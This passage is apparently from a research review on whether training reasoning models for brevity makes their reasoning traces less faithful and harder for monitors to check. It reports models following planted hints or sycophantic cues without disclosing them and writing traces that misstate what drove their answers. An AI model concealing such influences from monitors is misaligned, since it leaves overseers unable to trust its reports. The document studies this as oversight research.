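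To test whether the model uses a value that the probe found, researchers can copy part of the activations from one question into another. Suppose a second question asks the price of six pens at 5 pounds for three, with 30% off. The two packs cost 10 pounds before the discount and 7 pounds after it. The researchers run the model on this question, copy the activations in which the probe found the 10, and insert them while the model answers the original question about twelve pens. The new answer depends on what they copied.

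| What the copied activations contain | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|
| Price before the discount (10) | 9.00 |
| Final answer (7.00) | 7.00 |
| Number of packs (2) | 3.60 |
| Price of a pack (5) | 18.00 |
| Discount (30%) | 5.60 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 7.20 |

9.00 is the only answer consistent with a model that takes the price before the discount from its activations and then subtracts 10%. Getting this specific answer is much better evidence than getting any changed answer, since damage to almost any part of a model can make it answer wrongly. But if the copied activations contain both the number of packs and the price per pack, the model will also reach 9.00, by multiplying 2 by 5 and then subtracting the discount. To rule this out, the researchers should also try copying activations from later layers, after the multiplication would have taken place.

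A result of 7.20 would be harder to interpret. The model might keep the 8 in several places, so that replacing one copy has no effect. It might also discount the price of a pack first, and so compute 1.80 and never an 8. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with 1.80. They would need to list the possible routes in advance, as in a process test, and the addition example suggests that a model may use a route nobody has listed.

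To learn what the length penalty did, researchers would have to run the test on the same model before and after training. Before training, the model writes the 8 in its trace, and changing it to a 10 should produce 9.00 if the model uses the written number. They would also need to have this earlier version answer without a trace. If copying the 10 then produces 9.00, as it does after training, the model could already do the step internally, and training only stopped it from writing the step down. If copying works only after training, the penalty led the model to internalize a step it previously had to write. If copying never works but the trained model still answers correctly, the model may be getting the answer without computing the 8.

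There appears to be no direct evidence on whether length-penalized models still perform the steps they stop writing. Arora and Zanette, Aggarwal and Welleck, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared their models' text and answers before and after training, but not the intermediate values in the activations. Deng and colleagues show that a small model can learn to do a long calculation internally when training gradually removes the written steps, and Lindsey and colleagues show that a commercial model uses an intermediate fact it hasn't written. Neither result shows that a length penalty makes a reasoning model perform the steps it drops internally. Researchers could compare activations before and after training in models with public weights, such as the Qwen3-8B that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained with two different length rewards.

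## Do models trained to be brief stop naming what influenced them?

A hint test needs only a model's text and answers, while looking for unwritten steps requires examining its activations. Two groups ran hint tests on length-penalized models, including some of the same models, and reached opposite conclusions. Arora and Zanette found that fewer traces mentioned the hint after training with a length penalty, but researchers in early 2026 found that more traces stated that the answer depended on the hint.

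### Fewer traces mention the professor

Arora and Zanette gave their 7-billion-parameter models 5,000 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. They added hints such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D", picked out the answers that switched to the hinted option, and searched the reasoning traces for those answers for words such as "Stanford" or "Professor". The table shows the results, along with each model's average response length on CommonSenseQA, another multiple-choice test, as a rough guide to how much it wrote on such questions.

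| Model | Switched answers whose trace mentions the hint | Average tokens on CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 62.2% | 727 |
| Penalty weight α = 0.05 | 58.3% | 532 |
| α = 0.1 | 48.0% | 524 |
| α = 0.2 | 51.8% | 464 |
| α = 0.4 | 51.5% | 415 |
| Model without reasoning training | 30.1% | – |

They conclude that more compression generally makes a model less faithful, though still more faithful than one without reasoning training. All four penalized models had lower mention rates than the original, but the rate didn't fall steadily as the penalty grew. It was lowest at α = 0.1 and slightly higher with a penalty four times as strong. The models with α = 0.05 and α = 0.1 wrote almost equally long responses on CommonSenseQA, yet their mention rates differ by ten points, which suggests that shorter traces alone don't explain the drop.

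Some of these differences may be noise. The results don't include error bars or the number of switched answers. If 1,000 of the 5,000 answers switched, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 2.2 percentage points. The fall from 62.2% to 51.5% would be nearly five standard errors, and the rise from 48.0% to 51.5% would be about one and a half. Two models trained with the same weight can also differ by chance.

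The test also lacks a model trained in the same way without the penalty (α = 0), so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of reinforcement learning in general. Even that model would have been an imperfect control, because Arora and Zanette found that training without a penalty also shortened responses, by an average of 15% across three sets of mathematics problems. They traced this to their training software, which divided each response's contribution by its length and so favoured short correct responses over long ones. After they corrected the software, the average change was less than 1%.

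### More traces state that the answer depends on the hint

The people who gave Qwen3-4B the spelling test also ran the 2026 experiment, during a two-week research sprint. They trained Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano-8B on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems, with essentially the same reward. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

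Their test used 5,000 MMLU questions and several kinds of hint, including the professor's, which they borrowed from earlier work by Anthropic. They had a language model judge whether each trace stated that the answer depended on the hint, rather than searching for keywords. A trace that mentions the professor's view but claims to set it aside passes a keyword search but fails the judge's rule.

Under the judge's rule, the traces of Arora and Zanette's models stated reliance on the hint more often as the penalty increased, for every kind of hint. In the two newly trained models, this rate rose with both the penalty's weight and the number of training steps. The rate, measured on MMLU, rose roughly linearly with the reduction in the model's trace length on MATH-500.

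That line can't continue indefinitely, because a model with an empty trace can't name any influences. The strongest compression left Qwen3-4B with about 15% of its original output, and they could not go much further without damaging the model's abilities. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME held steady to that point, although one attempt at each of 30 problems is only a rough check.

### What each rule counts

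Both results can be true of the same model. For example, before training, 62 of 100 traces with switched answers might mention the professor, and 20 of those might also state that the answer depends on the professor. After training, 52 of 100 might mention the professor, and 30 of those might state the dependence. The keyword rate would then fall from 62% to 52% while the judge's rate rose from 20% to 30%. The number of traces that mention the hint without stating any reliance on it would drop from 42 to 22.

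A trace can end up in that middle group because the model restates the question with the hint included, considers the professor's view and claims to set it aside, or notes at the end that the professor agrees. Length penalties tend to remove restatement and second thoughts. A keyword search would count their removal as a loss of faithfulness even if the model had become no less likely to state that it relied on the hint. This explanation fits the figures, but confirming it would require classifying the lost mentions.

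The stricter rule is better for judging completeness. Suppose the model in the pens example writes "my colleague says 7.20, but I will work it out myself" and then copies the 7.20. The trace mentions the colleague but misstates the colleague's influence. A reader who has the prompt already knows about the note and needs to know whether the model used it.

The judge can't tell whether a statement of reliance is true, though. A model could write "the professor says C, so C" when it would have chosen C anyway. Jia and colleagues used a more direct check on arithmetic problems with hints. They flipped the hinted number's sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random value, and compared the effect of making the change in the prompt with the effect of making it in the trace.

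In the pens example, the check would be to change the colleague's 7.20 to 14.40 in the trace but not in the prompt. If the model then answers 14.40, the colleague's figure influences the answer through the trace. If the answer changes only when the figure in the prompt changes, the influence bypasses the trace, even if the trace mentions the colleague. Neither of the two hint studies includes this check.

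### Where the hint stands and which answers switch

The 2026 researchers also tried to reproduce the original result by searching for keywords. For all but one of Arora and Zanette's models, their rates agreed with the published ones within the 95% confidence interval, so the fall in mentions is unlikely to have been a mistake.

To get that agreement, they had to try the hint at the start, middle and end of the prompt, and its position changed the keyword rate considerably. For most of their own tests they put it in the middle, which is more common in such research and made the most answers switch. The headline results therefore differ in hint position as well as scoring, so scoring may not account for all of the disagreement.

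Both position and training can change which answers switch, and therefore which traces are included in the calculation. Unlike Fu and colleagues, neither study restricts the comparison to questions where both versions of a model followed the hint.

Both rates also include some switches that the hint did not cause. If 20 of 100 switches are accidental, those 20 traces correctly omit the hint but still count as failures. Suppose a model states its reliance on the hint in half of the 80 genuine cases, for a rate of 40%. If training made its answers steadier, so that only 10 of 100 switches were accidental, the rate would rise to 45% even though the model was no more likely to state its reliance. Less steady answers would lower the rate. This effect could have influenced either study's result.

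### Comparing traces of the same length

When Anthropic tested Claude and DeepSeek-R1, the traces in which the models left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those in which they acknowledged it. That may explain the 2026 result. If a model already states its reliance more often in short traces, training could raise the rate merely by making more of its traces short.

To test this, the 2026 researchers sorted Qwen3-4B's traces for switched answers by length and calculated the rate within each range. They then estimated what the rate would have been if training had changed only the lengths:

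expected rate = sum over length ranges of (share of the trained model's traces in the range × original model's rate in that range)

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the original model's traces are short and half are long, and that it names what influenced it in 40% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, for an overall rate of 30%. After training, 90% of the traces are short. If both rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20%, or 38%. If the measured rate is 50%, then 8 points of the 20-point rise match the change in length, and the other 12 points, or 60% of the rise, need another explanation.

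In the real data, trace length left about 59% of the rise in stated reliance unexplained for the model with the strongest penalty. Even among traces of similar length, the penalized models stated their reliance more often than the original, so training must have changed something besides length. The researchers caution that shorter traces did not necessarily cause the other 41% of the rise.

Matching traces by length may slightly bias the comparison against the trained model. Anthropic's results suggest that models acknowledge hints less often on harder questions. A 500-token trace from the trained model probably answers a harder question than a 500-token trace from the original, since the original would have written more on the same question. The comparison would then be between the trained model's harder questions and the original's easier ones, and 59% would be too low.

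The rate could also be too high because it pools all kinds of hint, so the kinds that switch more answers count for more. If training made Qwen3-4B more easily swayed by the hints it readily acknowledges, the pooled rate would rise even if the rate for each kind of hint stayed the same. Arora and Zanette's models improved on every kind of hint by the judge's rule. This makes pooling less likely to be the main cause, but the length comparison used a different model.

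In every version of Qwen3-4B, the rate was highest for traces in the same range of lengths and lower for shorter or longer ones. A stronger length penalty could therefore push most traces below that range and reverse the gain.

Nobody has a good explanation for the rest of the difference. The 2026 researchers suspected backtracking, because in a version trained without a penalty, traces with more backtracking were more likely to state reliance on the professor than other traces of the same length. After reading examples, they speculated that the model sometimes alternates between its own answer and the hinted one until it cites the hint to decide. But on hinted questions, the version with the strong penalty backtracked about as often per token as the version without one, so backtracking doesn't explain the difference between them.

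Citing the professor may also be the shortest way to justify the hinted answer. A model that conceals the hint has to argue for an option it did not originally choose, which can take paragraphs, while "the professor says C" takes a few tokens. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit Anthropic's finding that traces that don't acknowledge the hint are longer.

### Asking the model afterwards

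The 2026 researchers also showed each model the question, its trace and its answer, and asked it directly whether the hint had been a significant input into its decision. Models often lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question, so the researchers also asked the reverse, whether the model could confirm that it had not relied on the hint. A model scored 1 if it acknowledged the hint both times, 0.5 if it did so once and 0 if never. A model that always said "yes" would therefore get 0.5.

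When the trace mentioned the hint, the penalized model acknowledged the hint's influence more often than the original model did. But the two models were answering questions about different traces, and the penalized model's traces might have made the influence more obvious. So the researchers gave the original model's traces to the penalized model, which still acknowledged the influence more often than the original model did with the same traces.

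In this control, the penalized model had not written the traces or made the decisions it was asked about, so its answers can't be reports of what influenced it. They show that it has become more inclined to conclude, from a prompt and a trace, that a hint mattered. This inclination might also explain its answers about its own traces.

This test asked only about switched answers, for which "yes, the hint mattered" is usually correct. A model that always said yes would therefore get full marks. Checking whether the penalized model has become more accurate would also require asking about answers that the hint did not change and counting false admissions. The main hint test has the same flaw, because a model that credited the professor in every trace would score 100% under the judge's rule.

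The reported gain covers only traces that already mention the hint, where a reader has some warning. Traces that don't mention the hint matter most for completeness, and a follow-up question would be most useful for those.

### How far the results reach

Both groups trained on mathematics problems without planted hints. The length penalty therefore never applied to sentences such as "the professor says C, so C", and any change in such sentences on MMLU was a side effect of learning to write shorter mathematics. A penalty might have a different effect if the training questions contained cues that helped the model answer.

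Jia and colleagues trained a model on problems of this kind, with hints that were usually reliable. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but the rate at which it mentioned them stayed low and unstable. A length penalty would reward the model for leaving the hint out of correct responses, but neither of the two hint studies combines hints with a length penalty.

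The kind of hint also limits what the results show about monitoring. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time. When Anthropic gave models information they had supposedly obtained without authorization, R1 acknowledged it 19% of the time and Claude 41%. These tests differ in more than the hint, so the gap between 59% and 19% isn't a precise measure of the hint's effect. Still, a model that often mentions a professor's opinion may be much less likely to mention an influence that a monitor needs to catch.

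Arora and Zanette's paper passed peer review for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, but it is about saving tokens, and the hint test is a brief side experiment. The 2026 work had no peer review and took much less time than a normal research project, but it examined the question in more depth. The researchers also published their traces with the judge's verdicts, so anyone who distrusts the judge can rescore them.

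The studies support the fairly narrow conclusion that, after this kind of training, small models mention a planted hint less often, but are more likely to say so when they follow one. The evidence for the first finding comes mainly from one family of models, and the second finding depends on a single language model's judgement of what counts as stating reliance. All the models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models probably have. Both groups also used nearly the same reward, so their results can't show whether other forms of length pressure, such as those that Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared in October 2026, have the same effect.

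## Does the kind or the amount of length pressure matter?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three forms of length pressure on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B: ThinkPrune's hard cutoff, L1's target length in the prompt, and the Kimi penalty, which favours responses that are shorter than others to the same question. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the earlier OpenAI paper that introduced the monitoring score used here, gives length penalties as one reason to expect traces to become harder to monitor.

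All nine models trained on the same 2,223 competition problems. Lewis-Lim and colleagues then ran each L1 model with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which brought the total to 15 settings. In each setting they tested whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's decision in a similar case, and whether a monitor can tell from the trace that a planted cue influenced the answer.

### Predicting the model's next decision

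The decision tasks come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which also introduced this version of simulatability gain. In six of them, the model predicts something about a person, such as whether an employee will soon leave a company. In the seventh, it chooses which group of people a self-driving car should spare. The related questions are real cases from the same dataset that differ in one or two details. The table shows the simulatability gain in each setting, with the model's consistency in brackets.

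| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% (89.1%) | 29.8% (90.9%) | 38.4% (91.9%) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0% (87.9%) | 29.6% (91.3%) | 38.5% (91.5%) |
| Kimi penalty | 23.0% (84.9%) | 33.1% (90.9%) | 29.7% (88.8%) |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% (88.0%) | 30.6% (89.4%) | 21.5% (84.7%) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% (87.1%) | 26.4% (89.3%) | 21.3% (84.4%) |
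| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% (86.2%) | 25.3% (87.8%) | 20.3% (83.2%) |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings: eight of the nine L1 settings, two of the three models with the Kimi penalty and one of the three with ThinkPrune. A large reduction in length did not always lower the gain. L1 made Olmo3-7B's traces about 70% shorter, and the gain fell from 38.4% to about 21%. The Kimi penalty made Qwen3-8B's traces 65% shorter, but the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

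That contrast is probably weaker evidence about the two rewards than it seems, because L1 training went badly on Olmo3-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 92% to about 70% at every budget. It also barely adjusted its length to the budget in the prompt, averaging 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens on those problems for budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000. Qwen3-8B lost only one percentage point of accuracy under the Kimi penalty. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 model lost far less accuracy than Olmo3-7B, but they had trained it on 40,000 problems. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used far fewer, and they trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed.

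Lost accuracy does not explain all the results, though. With the Kimi penalty, Qwen3-4B was as accurate on MATH-500 as before, but its traces became 75% shorter and the gain fell by almost ten points. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the smaller gain. By contrast, with the 512-token budget, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a sample of MATH-500 problems fell from 92% to 68%, but the gain did not fall.

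The L1 budgets isolate the effect of length better, because the trained weights stay the same and only the number in the prompt changes. On MMLU-Redux, a re-checked set of MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 235 tokens with the tightest budget and 1,438 with the loosest. On the decision tasks, its gain was higher with the tightest budget, 30.6% against 25.3%. The budget made little difference for the other two models. All three models answered most consistently with the tightest budget. Writing less when answering did not make these models harder to predict, so the cause is more likely to be how training changed them.

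The cause could even be the mathematics training itself, because the experiment has no model trained on the same problems without length pressure. ThinkPrune is the closest to such a control, since its reward ignores length once a response fits the limit. It preserved the gain on two of the three models, which points towards length pressure as the cause, but it lowered the gain on Qwen3-4B.

### Less consistent answers

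Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the losses to models answering the same question less consistently across attempts. Across the 15 settings, the change in gain correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but at only 0.46 with trace length relative to the original model.

Both correlations are rough estimates because they rest on only 15 settings. If the settings were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.64 to 0.96 for consistency and about −0.07 to 0.79 for length. These intervals overlap, and the true uncertainty is larger because nine of the settings come from only three trained models. Part of the correlation with consistency is also mathematically unavoidable, because no observer can reliably predict an answer that varies.

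A better test is the calculation described earlier, which estimates how much of each loss comes from the lower ceiling on the gain. Before training, Qwen3-4B's gain was 32.7% out of a possible 64.0%, or about half. After training with the Kimi penalty, the possible gain was 49.2%, so equally informative traces would have produced a gain of about 25%. The actual gain was 23.0%, so the lower ceiling accounts for about four fifths of the loss.

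By this calculation, inconsistency explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where the gain fell. The other three settings all use Qwen3-4B. For L1 with budgets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, inconsistency explains only about a quarter of the loss, so most of it must come from less informative traces or from observers making less use of them.

Inconsistency also explains the changes after training better than it explains the low scores before training. The original Olmo3-7B scored 38.4% out of a possible 73.0%, so perfectly consistent answers would have removed less than half of its shortfall from 100%. Mayne and colleagues found the same in larger models without this training. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%.

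The largest loss was on the diabetes task. The original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the rest, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces, so anyone who read one trace could predict most of its other answers. After L1 training, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and the gain from 76.7% to 11.8%. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed it reliably.

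These figures don't show that the traces left anything out, because simulatability gain can be low whether or not a trace is complete. For example, the model might write in one attempt that the patient's glucose is raised, so the answer is yes, and in the next that it is raised but below the diabetic range, so the answer is no. If the model reaches its answer as it writes, each trace could fully explain its own answer but still be of little help in predicting the next one. If the model instead settles on an answer first and then cites glucose either way, the trace omits whatever determined the answer.

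Unstable answers and inaccurate traces may go together. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, split traces into steps, identified which earlier steps logically support each later one, and estimated how much the model's predictions also depended on earlier text outside that support. Across mathematical and other multi-step problems, the model's uncertainty about an answer tended to rise with the answer's dependence on such text. Their measure doesn't require an observer to guess the model's answers, so it has no ceiling of the kind described above. However, the models had not been trained for brevity, and the association doesn't show which of the two causes the other.

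Training made answers less consistent on some tasks but more consistent on others. On a task about whether bank customers respond to marketing, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and the gain rose by around 20 points. On breast cancer recurrence, Qwen3-8B's consistency rose from 84.2% to between 90% and 95%, and the gain rose by 10 to 19 points. A developer therefore can't assume that the effect on one kind of decision will be the same on another.

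### Traces that mislead when the answer changes

Some of the loss does come from the text. That part is concentrated in pairs of cases where the model's answer changed from the first to the second, which is where a reader most needs to know what could change the decision.

Even before training, observers who read the models' traces were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than observers who didn't, whereas knowing a model's most common answers would have raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points. After training, the traces lowered observers' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

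The two diabetes patients who differed only in genetic risk, described earlier, were one such pair. Mayne and colleagues describe a similar case with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. The model chose to do nothing, and its stated reason was that it avoids active measures when the numbers of deaths are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Across the 18 models in their study, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

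Shorter traces could plausibly make this worse because length penalties remove backtracking faster than other text. Even when a sentence such as "wait, her genetic risk might matter more" doesn't change the answer, it shows a reader that the decision was close. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not check whether the traces had lost such sentences.

### Detecting a planted cue

The traces held up better when a monitor had to detect a planted cue. One test measured sycophancy, which is adjusting an answer to please the user. The model had to help a user with a decision or a question of opinion, such as whether tax credits for clean energy are good policy. The conversation also included either a short profile giving the user's views or material from which the model had to infer them, such as emails or browsing history. The monitor, a DeepSeek model, read only the trace and was told to assume no influence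 when in doubt.

No model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale after training, even when its traces became up to 70% shorter. The raw material was harder for the monitor than the profile, but training affected both similarly. The models also did not become more sycophantic. The cue's effect on the answer changed by less than three percentage points in 22 of 26 comparisons and weakened in the other four.

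Even the shortest traces began by summarizing the user's profile and connected it to the answer, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". One sentence is enough to disclose such an influence. The model may also keep that sentence because the user's situation is part of what it was asked to consider.

The medical cues are easier to drop. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used 150 exam questions with five options and added a sentence favouring a wrong option, saying either that most colleagues choose it or that doctors diagnose it most often. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on the monitorability score. But with L1's 512-token budget, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

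A monitor can score well on such a test without using the reasoning. If it flagged every response that gave the cued answer and no others, it would score close to 1 as long as the model rarely gave that answer without the cue. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found this problem in a small test with authority hints. Their monitor correctly separated changed from unchanged answers, but so did a rule that looked only at the answer. The monitor for the medical questions had instructions not to infer influence from a matching answer alone, and the low scores under the tight budget suggest that it followed them at least some of the time.

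### Cues left out and cues played down

Under the tight budget, the two Qwen models obscured the medical cue in different ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning it. Of the responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the cue in the trace, compared with 6% for the original model. In one example, a 15-year-old develops rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery, and the cue favours the wrong drug. Both the original and trained models chose that drug. The original gave the cue as its reason, while the trained model made a clinical case for the drug and never mentioned the cue.

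Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on clinical grounds, as in the osteosarcoma trace quoted earlier. The share of such traces rose from 11% to 37%. The monitor's rules count them as failures to disclose, which would be unfair if the cue had only confirmed the answer. But under the same budget, the sentence about colleagues raised the probability of the wrong answer by 31 percentage points, up from 21 in the original model, so in many of these responses the cue must have helped determine the answer.

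A reader who has the prompt can still check a cue whose importance is understated in the trace, but has nothing to follow up if the cue is missing from it.

The tight-budget result also limits what we can conclude from the more encouraging of the two hint studies, in which stronger penalties made Qwen3-4B state its reliance on a hint more often. The two experiments used different rewards and cues, so they don't contradict each other. But Qwen3-4B stated its reliance most often in traces of medium length, and a 512-token budget may push too many of its traces below that range.

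### Short for which model?

Absolute trace length didn't predict which models failed to mention a cue on the medical questions, although it should have if mentioning a cue takes a certain amount of room. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against 0.83. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the drop in mentions depended more on how far training had shortened the traces relative to the original model, with a correlation of 0.68.

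The models normally write very different amounts. On MMLU-Redux, the original Olmo3-7B averaged 3,162 tokens and the original Qwen3-8B averaged 1,595. Under the tight budget, Olmo3-7B averaged 783 tokens, a quarter of its original length. With ThinkPrune, Qwen3-8B averaged fewer tokens, 588, but this was a larger share of its original length, 37%. A model that usually writes long traces may mention a cue only after a long preamble, and so omit it when it has to stop early.

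The best evidence that the amount of compression matters comes from Qwen3-4B, where the same L1 model lost little with a budget of 3,000 tokens and progressively more with 1,000 and 512. This comparison can't separate relative from absolute length, because both fall together within one model. Separating them requires comparisons between models, and there were only three original models. With 13 trained settings in the cue tests, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.68 would be roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

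Relative length doesn't explain everything either. On MMLU-Redux, Olmo3-7B averaged 590 tokens under the Kimi penalty and 783 under the tight budget. Yet Lewis-Lim and colleagues single out only the tight budget for its large losses on the medical questions. Either the kind of pressure matters too, or the failed L1 training on that model caused those losses.

Developers would probably notice a problem with the models in which the medical cues became hard to detect, because the 512-token budget also made those models less accurate. Accuracy fell by 8 to 14 percentage points on MMLU-Redux, depending on the model, and by 20 to 24 on MATH-500. Few developers would accept that much compression anyway. On Qwen3-4B, however, the Kimi penalty lowered simulatability gain without any such loss of accuracy.

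### A larger model and other kinds of harm

Nobody appears to have replicated this study yet. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest independent evidence in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They compressed the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights and about 15 times as many parameters as the largest model above. Their penalty applies only when every response to a question is correct, and only to responses longer than the median for that question. For example, if the responses to a question were all correct and were 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens long, they would earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The median falls as the model writes less, so the pressure to write shorter responses continues.

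The adapters were trained on science questions from GPQA, and a language model graded the traces for coverage and legibility, each from 0 to 4. The score in the table is √(coverage × legibility).

| | Original | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trace on GPQA | 681 tokens | 315 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Score on GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
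| Score on AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Accuracy on AIME | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

More compression went with less complete or less readable traces. The first 100 steps removed 366 tokens from the median GPQA trace and lowered the score by 0.18. The next 100 removed only 85 tokens but lowered it by a further 0.14, about three times as much per token. This would fit if the early cuts removed mostly repetition and the later ones removed reasoning that a reader needs. The scores remained high in absolute terms, but accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points, which Anwar and colleagues describe as part of a slight effect on performance. The experiment tested only one kind of length pressure, so it supports the idea that the amount matters but can't show whether the kind does.

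Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide broader support for the view that the kind of pressure matters. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, they tested whether compressed models remain safe, avoid making things up and cope with several languages. Compression often made models worse in at least one of these respects, and the damage differed between methods. These results concern models' behaviour rather than their traces, but they fit the finding that two methods can save similar numbers of tokens and change a model in different ways.

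The training data may matter as much as the reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that the gains in monitorability from reinforcement learning depend strongly on the data, including its diversity. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained only on competition mathematics, where the problems include no patients, coworkers or users to please. A length penalty applied to medical questions might remove different sentences than one applied to mathematics.

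They also could not test agents (models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions), where they see growing concern about oversight. They considered SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that adds a hidden harmful objective to such a task and tests whether a monitor can detect it. In preliminary runs, even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough for a comparison.

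## Does more reasoning at run time give a more complete trace?

A developer who wants shorter traces can retrain a model to be brief or run the same model at a lower effort setting. Retraining changes the model's weights, so it can affect which hints the model follows and how consistently it answers, as well as how much it writes. A lower effort setting prompts the model to write less without changing its weights. A model might therefore disclose less at a lower effort setting but more after being retrained for brevity.

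Lewis-Lim and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with L1 and also lowered its reasoning budget. The medical cue became hard to detect mainly when the budget fell, while most of the loss on the decision tasks came with retraining.

### One model at several effort settings

In December 2025, OpenAI published results from 13 evaluations that use 24 test environments. The evaluations include hint tests, process tests and tests of whether a monitor can predict a property of the response, such as cheating. OpenAI ran its reasoning models at different effort settings and found that the average monitorability score rose with the length of the traces.

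Because each model kept the same weights, this is better evidence about run-time length than a comparison between different models. But a model that reasons for longer may also follow fewer hints or cheat less often. The responses that count as positive cases at high effort may therefore differ from those at low effort, and a higher score could partly reflect easier cases.

OpenAI also found that, in almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. When OpenAI let the monitor reason for longer about responses from o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, the monitor improved faster if it could read the trace. Some of the evidence in a trace apparently takes effort to find, so a careless reader may miss some of what a long trace contains.

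The average combines different kinds of disclosure. In the pens example, more effort might lead a model to add the line 8 × 0.9 = 7.20, which would help it in a process test, or the sentence "my colleague says 7.20, so I will go with that", which would help it in a hint test. A rising average doesn't show which became more common. Some influences also stay hidden. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, a sycophancy test built from ethical judgements about real-life anecdotes, although its models did well on most of the other tests.

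### A longer trace or more traces?

Zaman and Srivastava's abstract seems to support the same conclusion from hint tests, but their larger budget at run time consisted of the repeated attempts described earlier, not more tokens per trace. The abstract states that larger budgets greatly increase how often models mention a hint, and suggests that tight token limits explain much of the apparent unfaithfulness.

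They decided against longer traces because a model with a higher limit may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue may produce text unlike anything it wrote in training. These reasons are sensible, but the claim about token limits remains untested. If a model mentions a hint in one trace out of ten, the missing mentions could be due to lack of room or to chance, and sampling more traces of the same length can't distinguish between these explanations.

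Their tests on larger models show that the result depends on the model as well as the hint. With Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, further attempts raised the chance of a mention for all three kinds of hint, and most for the professor's. With Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning training, they helped with the professor's hint but did little for the others, much as in the smaller models. Reasoning training may make a model more likely to mention a hidden answer in the metadata, but the difference could also come from the length of Qwen3-32B's traces, since the two models differ in both respects.

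### Why incomplete traces can be the longer ones

Anthropic found in 2025 that traces which left out the hint tended to be longer, the opposite of what OpenAI's result suggests. Anthropic compared traces for different questions, while OpenAI compared different effort settings, so both can be right if hard questions produce long traces and also make models less likely to mention a hint.

The figures below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the average trace length and the share of traces that mention the hint.

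| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 200 tokens, 60% | 800 tokens, 70% |
| Hard questions | 1,500 tokens, 20% | 5,000 tokens, 30% |

More effort raises the share of traces that include the hint by ten points on both easy and hard questions. In a sample of 100 switched answers of each kind at low effort, 80 traces would include the hint, 60 of them easy and 20 hard, with an average length of 525 tokens. The 120 traces that omit it would average 1,067 tokens. Someone who saw only that the incomplete traces were twice as long might wrongly conclude that asking the model to write less would make it disclose more.

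Anthropic's results suggest that models acknowledge hints less often on harder questions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports the same for two small reasoning models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Their monitorability scores fell as logic puzzles got larger, and were lower on GPQA's difficult science questions than on the easier ones in MMLU. The paper's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to an easier question in its trace, but may rely on the hint without saying so when a question is too hard for it.

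Difficulty may not be the only reason that traces omitting the hint are longer. Arguing for the hinted answer without citing the hint may itself take more words, even on an easy question. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare traces that mention the hint with traces that don't, using the same question and effort setting. If the traces that omit the hint were still longer, difficulty could not be the reason.

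### More room during training

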